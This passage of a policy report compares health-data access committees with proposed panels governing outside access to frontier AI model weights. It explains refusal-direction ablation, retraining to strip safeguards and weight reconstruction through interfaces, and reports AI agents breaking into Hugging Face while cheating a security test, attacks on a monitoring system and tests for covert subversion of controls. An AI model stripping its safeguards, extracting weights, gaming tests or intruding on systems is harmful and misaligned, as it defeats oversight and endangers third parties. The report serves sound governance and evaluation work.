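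IGARD had independent members but no control over the outcome, whereas NIH's committees control the outcome but lack independent members. Which gap matters more depends on what the data holder is tempted to do. A drug company may want to turn away its critics, so an outside panel needs the final decision. An organisation that wants the data for its own programmes can avoid an awkward review by classing the request as routine, so the panel's control over which requests it reviews matters more. The panel can also lose that control more easily without anyone noticing, because the holder never has to reject advice in public. An easy partial remedy is to let members inspect a random sample of the requests that staff approved alone, as both NHS groups did.

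### Consent, public benefit and sound science

*Health data research and the public interest*, an interview study of committee members in New Zealand, Singapore, the UK and the US, uses a hypothetical request that shows how three common tests differ. In it, an education ministry asks for genomic data from a government-funded platform. The ministry would link the data to its own records to predict how far children will go in education and target educational programmes better.

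The committee would check consent first. If participants agreed only to health research, the ministry's request fails at once. If they agreed to research of any kind, it probably passes, although the committee must still decide whether targeting school programmes counts as research.

Scientific soundness depends on what the data can support. In the example, a genetic score explains about 12% to 16% of the variance in educational attainment, and about half of that reflects indirect effects of the parents' genes. Even at 16%, using the score reduces the typical prediction error by only about 8% (1 − √0.84). The score could be useful in research on populations, but it predicts poorly for any one child. A committee that tests soundness should ask the ministry how it plans to choose pupils.

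Of the three, public benefit leaves the most room for judgement. Early help could do some children a lot of good, but a low score might also lower teachers' expectations, and schools can already find struggling pupils from their marks. Two careful committees could both read the rules correctly and still weigh these points differently.

The consent test gives the most predictable answers when the permitted uses are clear, which is why people have tried to automate it, but they are not always clear. In the global survey *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 29% of committee members named differing interpretations of the data sharing terms as a common cause of delay, and 63% said their committee often or always went back to the original consent form. The soundness test is predictable when a committee can turn it into a checklist item, such as CSDR's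 requirement for a statistician, but the committee must still use its judgement to decide whether the statistician's plan is good.

Committees apply different tests partly because the data they oversee was collected under different consent. NIH committees can mostly match requests to the data's consent labels, while the NHS groups often have no consent to rely on and must judge whether the public would benefit enough. Cheah and Piasecki, writing about research data, recommend that every committee consider who is applying, what they want to do, exactly which data they need, and the likely benefits and risks, though committees could easily disagree about how to apply these criteria.

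### The same request, different answers

Committees seldom receive identical requests, so outsiders can rarely measure how much they agree. In *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity*, Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025) sent the same mock application to Australian research ethics committees, which help decide whether researchers may reuse trial data but are not data access committees. The fictional applicants asked for individual records from a 2018 trial of oxygen levels for very premature babies, including what parents had reported about their finances and mental wellbeing.

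Half the committees received a version in which the parents had given broad consent to future research. In the other version, the consent form did not mention future research, and the applicants asked the committee to waive the need for consent.

| Version | Approved | Wanted changes or more information | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad consent (6 reviews) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Consent form silent (12 reviews) | 0 | 10 | 2 |

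Two committees picked at random from the six have a 20% chance of having reached the same outcome, the lowest possible for six committees with three options. For the twelve, the chance is 70%, but nearly all of that agreement was to postpone the decision. The six reviews show that committees can still disagree about a request after the consent question is settled, even though one would expect broad consent to make the request easier. Six reviews are too few to show that broad consent made committees disagree more.

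The committees' comments suggest why. Warren and colleagues counted 47 themes across the 18 reviews, only 11 of which came up in at least half the reviews. Some committees reopened the ethics of the original trial. One wrote that it did not approve access for groups outside the department that had treated the patients. Several objected that the trial's data still existed after five years, although the trial team had never promised to destroy them. In comments on whether the records were truly de-identified, committees accepted the applicants' claim 35% of the time and disputed it 35% of the time. In comments on the study's merit and integrity, they were satisfied 32% of the time and dissatisfied 28% of the time.

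Members also had little idea how unusual their views were. Warren and colleagues scored each committee by the share of its themes that were among the 11 common ones. The committee with the lowest score, 0.17, was highly confident that others would decide as it had.

The sample is small. Of 188 committees invited, 34 (18%) agreed to take part and 18 (just under 10%) returned a review. Nine withdrew because of workload and staffing. Warren and colleagues also filled the application with known difficulties to provoke discussion, so committees probably agree more on ordinary requests than they did in this study.

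The committees split even though they all work from the same National Statement on ethical research. In *Same Data, Different Decisions*, an article from ARDC, the Australian data infrastructure body that supported the study, Lisa Eckstein points to the statement's wording on when it is "impracticable" to contact participants again. A committee might take that to mean impossible, expensive or merely burdensome. Vanessa Warren says in the same article that some variation is healthy, because committees should reflect local circumstances. That is reasonable for questions about a particular community, but harder to defend when a committee is deciding whether a given set of records could identify someone.

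### Workload, training and speed

The global survey, run between March and June 2022, is the broadest source on how data access committees work, but it had only 35 respondents and no reported response rate. Its authors recruited some respondents from a working group that three of the authors lead. People who join such a group probably care more than most about procedure.

Most committees were small and not very busy. Four-fifths had ten members or fewer, and 57% received fewer than ten requests a month. Six respondents said their committee received more than 100 requests a month, but only two said it reviewed that many. Either backlogs were growing or staff were settling some requests before committee review. Half of the respondents had seen requests rise over time, and 41% said demand was steady.

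Reviewing was a side task for most of the 35, and only 10 had it in their job description. Nearly all held a graduate or professional degree, but 15 had served for two years or less. The published results do not cover training, which is a serious gap, because a geneticist who joins a committee may never have had to interpret a consent form.

Committees also differ in who reviews requests and how they decide. The full committee took part in reviews in 37% of cases, a few members did in 52%, and one person reviewed requests alone in 11%. Forty-one percent of committees decided by majority, another 41% decided by unanimity, and in most of the rest the chair decided. The same split of opinion can therefore lead one archive to approve a request and another to refuse it.

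Of the 33 members who gave a time for reviews, 12 said less than a week and nine said four weeks or more. This variation hurts researchers who combine data sets from several committees. If each of four committees has a 27% chance (nine in 33) of taking at least four weeks, and the chances are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.73⁴).

Committee members mostly blamed applicants for delays. 71% said incomplete forms were a common cause, compared with 34% for checking the researcher's identity and 23% for checking the institution's legitimacy. Data holders share the blame if they do not explain what they want. *Improving transparency in data access processes* (Macaulay, Bellavia and colleagues) reports a late 2022 review of the websites of 72 British data holders and related organisations. About 80% lacked an openly available application form or a detailed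 account of how the holder assessed requests.

Researchers can wait years for approval even when a committee meets its own deadline. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to the creation of the new Health Data Research Service* reports that the Confidentiality Advisory Group's applicants received a final outcome within 60 days in 99% of the cases it reviewed in 2024. But CHAMPION, a British linked-data study described in the population data science journal IJPDS (2026), needed 44 forms and nearly two years for its first approvals, even though it reused data from an earlier study. New or updated data took another 18 months, and renewals and amendments required 92 more forms. The applicants had to satisfy several regulators and data holders, who asked overlapping questions, so a faster committee would have helped with only part of the process.

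### The Global Alliance's standards

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) has tried to make committees' procedures more alike. Its *Data Access Committee Review Standards Toolkit* begins by noting that committees have no common standard operating procedures. It warns that overly strict rules hold back research, while overly loose ones endanger privacy and trust.

The toolkit's main document is a policy of 2021 that sorts its recommendations into "essential" and "desired". As GA4GH describes it, a committee can use the policy to draw up:

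- its terms of reference and operating procedures;
- a procedure for access requests;
- a response to data leaks;
- progress reports from users.

A review can end with access, a request for clarification or a rejection.

GA4GH later added *Model Data Access Agreement Clauses*, based on a study of agreements its partner projects already used. A separate *Accountability Policy* covers monitoring and the response to rule-breaking, and encourages those responsible to track each chain of access back to the source of the data.

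These documents should be most useful to a new or poorly funded committee, which can copy procedures instead of inventing them. Established committees may gain less, since 82% of committees in the 2022 survey already had written operating procedures, though only 63% had terms of reference. The Australian exercise also suggests that the documents' usefulness is limited, because committees can follow the same rules and still reach opposite conclusions.

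The standards also do not appear to be aimed at independence. Jonathan Lawson, who helped lead the work, describes committees as "supervised by their institutions". A committee made up entirely of a data holder's staff could have excellent procedures by these standards.

### Monitoring after approval

Data holders put much less effort into checking on users than into choosing them. Understanding Patient Data complains that those who approve access get little or no feedback on whether projects achieve their goals. Without that feedback, a committee cannot learn which applicants' promises to believe.

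Macaulay and colleagues report a British survey from June 2021, in which members of a public advisory board contacted 45 organisations in an alliance of data holders and research bodies, and 22 replied (49%). About half of those could supply policies on audits, monitoring and penalties for misuse. Only eight gave links to a register of data uses, and nine had members of the public on their committee. The organisations that did not reply were probably no better, so these figures may overstate how well the sector performs.

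The alliance responded in August 2023 with Transparency Standards, a list of 28 recommended actions. They include publishing audit outcomes and examples of both successful and unsuccessful applications. Grants of up to £15,000 helped 19 organisations adopt some of these actions. The public board had separately recommended publishing committees' minutes, using IGARD's as the model. Publishing audit findings would help more with misuse, because minutes cover only what happens before the user receives any data.

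### Whether committees prevent misuse

Supporters of access committees often present them as protection against misuse. Part of that claim can be tested, because outsiders can sometimes see refusals, changes to requests and breaches by approved users.

Refusals are weak evidence of how well the committees work. They are rare at some committees, and many are for poor statistics or missing documents. Nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the data, but most were probably honest researchers who submitted flawed applications.

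Amended requests are better evidence because readers can compare what the applicant asked for with what the committee accepted. IGARD, for example, set an earlier deletion date for the chronic cough study. Holding less data for a shorter time reduces what a breach could expose, whether or not applicants are honest about their motives, provided that someone checks the deletion.

Breaches by approved users are evidence against the committees' effectiveness, since a committee had usually reviewed and approved the project. The UK Biobank data that sellers listed online in 2026 came from approved projects. In comments to NIH in March 2026, PRIM&R, a US research ethics association, and an accreditation body cited a January New York Times report about the misuse for "race science" of genetic data from more than 20,000 American children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study. The report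 raised concerns about how researchers had obtained the data as well as how they had used them. But the number of known breaches depends on how thoroughly anyone looks for them, so a data holder that started proper audits would seem to get worse because it would find more.

Committees' records don't show who decided not to apply. The forms, named officials and public register must deter some people with bad intentions, but they also deter honest researchers. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* cites interviews in which geneticists said that easier access led them to use private companies' data, which can be less genetically diverse than data in public archives. So committees may prevent more misuse, and more good research, than their records show.

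NIH restricted access to summary results in 2008, but others went on publishing such results openly, with no known harm. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between data with and without committee review, and for that kind of data, review seems to have prevented little. Extending the finding to individual records would be rash, because they are far more revealing.

On this evidence, committees can stop misuse that applicants disclose in their applications, and they reduce the amount of data at risk. There is little sign that they stop an approved user who lies, is careless or lends out a login.

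Warren and colleagues' mock application had no right answer, so it could measure only agreement. Researchers could run a better test by planting a definite fault in a mock application, such as a purpose that the consent rules out or a collaborator missing from the form, and counting how many committees notice it.

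## Who decides on outside access to frontier model weights now

The developers of frontier models decide which outsiders may examine the models' internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies' safety and security, describes outside access as being at the developer's discretion and often limited to a public interface. Since September 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun giving some evaluators much deeper access, but each company still chooses the evaluators and agrees the terms with them. Nothing in the announced terms suggests that any evaluator will receive a copy of the weights.

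### What researchers can do with weights

A language model passes a question through many layers of calculation. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and produces new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. An ordinary user sees only the final text. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this black-box access. With white-box access, a researcher gets the activations, the weights and the architecture (how the layers fit together). Gray-box access falls between the two.

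When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, an evaluator without the model's weights may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. An evaluator with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, then ask again. If it now gives useful answers, the safeguards had been hiding the knowledge, and a thief with a copy of the weights could get at it. A failure to get useful answers is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because someone else might retrain it more skilfully.

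The evaluator can also leave the weights alone and edit the activations while the model runs. If refusals go with a particular direction *r* (a list of numbers scaled to length one), the evaluator replaces a layer's activations *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

which removes the part of *h* that points along *r* and keeps the rest. In a toy layer with just two activations, (3, 4), and refusal along the first, the result is (0, 4). Real layers have thousands. Researchers can also read activations without changing them, for example to look for signs that a model has recognised a test, even if its answer doesn't mention it. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), white-box methods can uncover dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs miss entirely.

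A developer can spare evaluators some of this work by removing the safeguards itself and letting them query the altered model. The evaluators then have to trust that the developer removed the safeguards thoroughly.

### Copies, secure facilities and restricted interfaces

An evaluator with a copy of the weights could publish them in breach of contract. The developer could not undo this, just as NIH cannot retrieve data downloaded from dbGaP.

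In a secure facility, the evaluator works on the developer's machines, usually at its offices, and leaves with results but not the weights. With a restricted interface, the evaluator works remotely, sending instructions for the developer's servers to carry out and receiving selected activations or other internal measurements. Both arrangements resemble a secure data environment.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* supports both as ways to reduce the risk of leaks, but warns that internal measurements can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights. For example, if a layer is a table of weights *W* that turns an input *x* into *Wx*, an input with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else returns the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to each other position returns the other columns. If *x* has 10,000 positions, 10,000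 requests reveal every weight in the layer.

Real models are harder to copy this way, because their layers do more than multiply and an interface can limit which inputs users give a layer. But anyone checking the outputs faces the same problem NIH had with summary results in 2008, because numbers that look harmless individually may be revealing when combined.

### Access before September 2026

Government institutes were among the first outsiders to get early access. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

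CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have both tested OpenAI's systems under voluntary arrangements. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. The UK institute saw more of the system. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, it received versions of models with some protections lifted and could see some of their intermediate reasoning. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

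METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had the most varied access of any outside group. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that models might sabotage the company's work, METR saw the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published an account of the exercise in March 2026.

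A few academics have had access to data about how people use models. Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford, as well as METR, analyse about 250,000 conversations with its Claude models from April and May 2026, using a tool that protects users' privacy. The groups chose their own questions. Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude. These conversations resemble health records more than weights do, because they contain what people have said about themselves.

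In each case the company approved the access. None of these accounts describes a process in which any qualified researcher could apply and, if turned down, learn why. Some developers publish even less. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, whereas NIH lists dbGaP's approved users.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test.

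The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but its staff would still have a reason to avoid offending a partner.

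In October Anthropic gave a METR team much wider access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content.

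Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier.

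Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and independence. For example, evaluators should not hold shares in the company. These published criteria are too general for a rejected evaluator to use in an appeal. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. But it may share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

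METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research gives an idea of what such terms mean in practice. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from the September commitment, but it too gave METR access to internal data and employees. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that the company's public August risk report understated the acceleration.

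Anthropic let those conclusions stand, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

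OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of it. Two of the assessors also published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
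|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly subvert OpenAI's controls | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models and monitor training | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access |
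| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Assessors have less access than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships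 with them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors as well. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection holds for Transluce, whose terms let OpenAI screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for screening, but only OpenAI decides whether someone fails.

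In October OpenAI fired three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them attributed their firing to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward.

OpenAI's list of what assessors may use includes "model checkpoints", which are versions of a model's weights saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms for METR cover "sampling" checkpoints, which means running them and collecting their outputs rather than receiving the weights. Goodfire's analysis of model internals comes nearest to white-box access. At Anthropic, METR's team can presumably run models that the public cannot, but it doesn't have the architecture,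 so its access falls short of white-box as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides. Under the terms it negotiated, Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which is close to a decision record. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives Transluce a better route of appeal than applicants have at UK Biobank, but the arrangement doesn't help researchers whom OpenAI never invited.

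### Legal duties

In the United States, outside access to frontier model weights rests on voluntary promises. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed a White House accord, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A separate executive order asks companies to volunteer for tests of their models' "advanced cyber capabilities", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this with the inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder.

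Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The power is for investigating compliance or serious risks, and it gives university researchers no right to see a model's internals for their own research.

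### Proposals for independent review

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager (2023) asked what kinds of access outside researchers need, and recommended research interfaces that allow deeper study than a public interface while the developer keeps the weights. Most later proposals have also concentrated on how much evaluators should see and how to secure that access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, for instance, calls for technical, legal and physical safeguards alongside deeper access.

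Fewer proposals address who should choose the researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) suggested that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts for safety testing. This resembles a data access committee, but it concerned people who use models through ordinary accounts, where a mistaken approval would do much less harm than with weights.

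Evaluators have focused on the terms of their own work. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These measures would let outsiders see when an evaluator had accepted bad terms, but the company would still choose the evaluator. Experts raised this concern with Reuters about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

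Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly money, because someone has to pay the evaluators. METR has shown that the money need not come from developers. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, and it takes no payment for its assessments. But it accepts free use of companies' models, and it could not do much of its work if they ended its access.

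### How weights differ from patient data

Model weights have no participant consent limiting their use, so whoever reviews a request must either set their own standard for acceptable purposes or accept the developer's rules. Personal information in the training data is a partial exception, since a model may reproduce some of it.

The people at risk are also different. A leaked medical record mainly hurts the patient, and sometimes the patient's family or ethnic group. If someone stripped the safeguards from a stolen model and used it to attack a hospital's computers, the victims might never have heard of the developer or the researcher who lost the copy. Nobody could have identified them beforehand to ask for their consent, and they could not have withdrawn, as UK Biobank's volunteers can.

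A data holder can limit the possible damage by sending less data, such as two years of hospital records instead of six. A developer cannot do the same for a small project that needs model weights, because half of the weights would be useless to most researchers and the full set contains everything the developer paid to create. The developer can still limit what evaluators do with the weights and for how long.

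Weights also have a commercial owner, which may want to keep out its critics, as a drug company may with its trial data. The developer has a stronger argument for secrecy than a drug company does, because a rival with the weights could run the product the same day, whereas a rival with a drug's trial records would usually still face a patent. The information that the developer most wants to protect may also be what the evaluator most needs. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that details of what was speeding up its research were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. That may well be true, but those details were also the evidence for METR's findings.

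A patient's diagnosis can remain sensitive for life, while a model loses commercial value as better ones appear. Developers might therefore agree to release older weights that they would never have released when new. The danger may fade more slowly than the commercial value, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after customers have switched to newer ones. Slow review would also be a bigger problem than it is with health records, because a newer model could appear before access is granted. METR published a review concerning Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 194 days later, which is about as long as researchers typically waited for trial data at CSDR.

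## Which features would carry over to a panel for model weights

No published account describes a working panel that rules on outside researchers' requests to study frontier model weights. Most conclusions about how such a panel should work are therefore inferences from the health committees' record. A few come from published proposals, which are cited by name.

The closest proposal is in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), where Liang, Bommasani and colleagues suggested a review board for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses. A developer would announce which models researchers could study. An applicant would submit two or three pages on the goals, the type of access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance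 and its ethics plan. The developer would then decide, and the public would know if the developer had departed from the board's recommendation. *Structured access* (2022) suggested a more powerful body, which would oversee a central repository of models, make standard decisions about access to each one and monitor compliance.

### An independent majority, with the developer's staff present

An outside chair and an outside majority make it harder for a data holder to talk a committee out of an objection. The holder's staff still need to attend, because they know the data and supply the papers. In June 2025, NHS England's advisers could not advise on a new legal basis for the national child mortality database because nobody had given them the relevant documents.

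The arrangement works only if there are enough qualified outsiders and the holder tells them what it knows. Both are harder for weights. Many people who understand a frontier model's internals work for a developer or used to, and a developer will hesitate to describe its architecture to someone who might later join a rival. NHS England faced a similar difficulty with confidential legal advice, and accepted lawyers' view that the independent members belong to the "client group" and so can read legally privileged documents. A developer could likewise extend its confidentiality rules to panel members.

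Liang and colleagues want developers on the board because a board without them might make unrealistic decisions, but they warn that the public would not trust a board dominated by developers. They don't propose numbers. NHS England's trouble with its quorum suggests that the developer's staff should attend and answer questions but have no vote, as in the advisory group's interim period, so that an absence cannot deprive the independent members of their majority. Only the developer whose model is under review should attend, so that competitors don't learn its secrets.

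### Lay members, and whom they would represent

METADAC could ask what someone born in 1958 would expect because the researchers who ran the 1958 study had made promises to their volunteers. A language model has no such volunteers, so a weights panel cannot reserve seats for participants.

The public has the most at stake, because people would suffer if a stolen model helped an attacker and would benefit if a researcher found a dangerous fault in time. Lay members should bring the public's view to the panel and ask whether a project's likely benefit justifies a risk that other people never agreed to take. A hospital's IT manager could speak well for the likely victims of an attack, but would count as a specialist rather than a lay member. The model's users have a separate claim to be heard when a project would use their conversations.

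NHS England tells the independent members of its group, including lay members, that they do not represent any employer, profession or other group. This rule suits a weights panel even better, because nobody could claim to represent everyone a stolen model might harm. Liang and colleagues hope for a board that reflects many institutions and demographic groups. Two lay members cannot reflect that range, but the panel could adopt METADAC's rule that a meeting is valid only if at least one lay member attends. It could also let lay members send back any summary they cannot understand.

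### A test of permitted purposes

NIH's committees apply a fairly predictable test because each study's consent materials set the limits on using its data. Without written limits, members of a weights panel would have to judge each project's merit for themselves, and health committees tend to disagree about merit.

The panel should have its test before the first request arrives. NHS England's advisers had worked under an interim framework since February 2023 and were still asking for the permanent one in June 2025. The test could consist of five questions:

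1. Is the purpose on a published list? The list might include dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, deception, bias and the leaking of personal information. It would exclude copying the model or building a competing product.
2. Does the team need the weights or activations? YODA asks whether summary data would answer the research question, according to Yale School of Public Health. The equivalent here is whether the team could use the model's public interface instead.
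3. What does the team want to take out of the facility?
4. Could the findings help someone misuse this model or another one, and how will the team handle that?
5. Has the facility passed a fixed security standard?

If the developer alone wrote the list of research topics, it could leave out any that might embarrass it. YODA's contract gives the project control over the criteria as well as the decisions, and a weights panel needs the same control. Like YODA's rules, and unlike CSDR's, the panel's rules should also state that a developer's own plans to study a question are no reason to refuse an outsider.

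### Binding decisions or published overrides

Johnson & Johnson gave YODA the final decision, although the company remains responsible for sharing its data lawfully. It could take this risk because most researchers work on a secure platform with records without names, so one bad approval should do limited damage. With model weights, the damage is limited in this way only while the weights stay in a secure facility. A panel's approval could therefore bind a developer to allow research inside the facility, but it should not bind a developer to hand over a copy of a current frontier model, because a single mistake could be irreversible.

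Even inside the facility, the developer needs some power to refuse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a company receive any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to deny it, and that the developer share that reason with them. The same rule would suit a panel. A developer could veto an approved project for a security reason, but would have to give that reason to the applicant and the panel. An outside security specialist could check that the reason was real.

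Liang and colleagues chose advice instead, and expect the discussion to change some developers' minds. IGARD's closure report gave no total for overrides, which suggests that disclosing each one separately is not enough. A panel should publish a running count of vetoes for each developer, with reasons in general terms.

The Department of Health and Social Care expects NHS England's SIRO to be able to stop data processing when the risk requires it. A developer should likewise be able to suspend a project immediately if it suspects a leak, and should then have a few days to justify the suspension to the panel.

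### Precedents and sample audits

Precedents work when a repeated request carries the same risk as the original. A team requesting model weights may use the same method on two models, but the newer model may be far more dangerous if someone misuses the findings.

A precedent for access to model weights should cover a named method in an approved facility, and lapse when a model reaches a new level of dangerous capability. For example, staff could approve a second study of how a model stores facts about geography, but they should refer a study of how it stores facts about viruses to the panel, even if the calculations are the same.

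The audits need to be larger than NHS England's. Suppose staff wrongly apply precedents in 5% of cases. A random sample of six files, the number the Advisory Group for Data reviewed in June 2026, would include at least one error only about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 files. A weights panel would probably have fewer precedent approvals than that in a year, at least at first, so its members should check them all.

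### Minutes with sensitive parts withheld

Published minutes let outsiders judge a committee's reasoning if the committee can explain most of its reasons without causing harm. The Department of Health and Social Care lets NHS England withhold information that could be exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. Private developers are not subject to the Act, so a weights panel would need its own short list of things to withhold. The list could reasonably include the model's architecture, the facility's defences, working methods for defeating safeguards, and unpublished test questions.

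Everything else should be public, including the applicant, the purpose, the type of access, the reasons and the final outcome, which the NHS minutes omit. Liang and colleagues also favour openness by default, with exceptions only for compelling reasons.

The panel should decide what to withhold after hearing from the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators indicate whether a redaction is material to their conclusions, and panel members could do the same in their minutes. A reader told that the deciding reason is confidential at least knows that the published reasons did not settle the case. The panel could also set a date for reviewing each redaction, since details of a facility may no longer need protection once it is retired.

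### Conflicts of interest

On a health committee, a member with a close link to an applicant usually declares it and leaves the room. This works if enough members remain for a quorum. When Claire Delaney-Pope left NHS England's discussion of Beamtree in June 2025, none of the staff members were available either, and the three independent members continued without a quorum.

Conflicts of interest would be much more common in AI. A panel member may have worked for the developer, own its shares, receive its research grants or hope for a job there. Someone who used to work for a competitor has the opposite bias. If the panel barred everyone with any past connection, it might have nobody left who could tell a sound interpretability study (research on a model's internal workings) from a poor one.

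A larger pool of reviewers would help a panel find enough specialists without conflicts of interest. Suppose each specialist has a 40% chance of a disqualifying link to the developer concerned, and the links are independent. At least three specialists could sit in 68% of cases with a panel of five, and in 99% with a pool of ten. The 40% is invented, and real links cluster because the same companies fund many laboratories, but the advantage of a larger pool does not depend on the exact figure.

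*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several remedies that others have proposed for outside assessors, including public declarations of interests, pooled funding, and having a regulator assign assessors in rotation from a list. Rotation suits a panel drawn from a pool, because the developer cannot predict who will hear a case and members have less time to grow close to the developer.

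Members should be disqualified from a developer's cases if they currently work for it, own shares in it or do other paid work for it. Former employees should be disqualified for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and their past employment should stay on the public register afterwards. Someone should check members' declarations, since the disclosures of CSDR's first panel differed between its website and a journal. Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods as one protection for developers' intellectual property. A panel also needs them to protect its own independence, by stopping members from moving straight into jobs at companies whose cases they have just decided.

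### Deadlines and appeals

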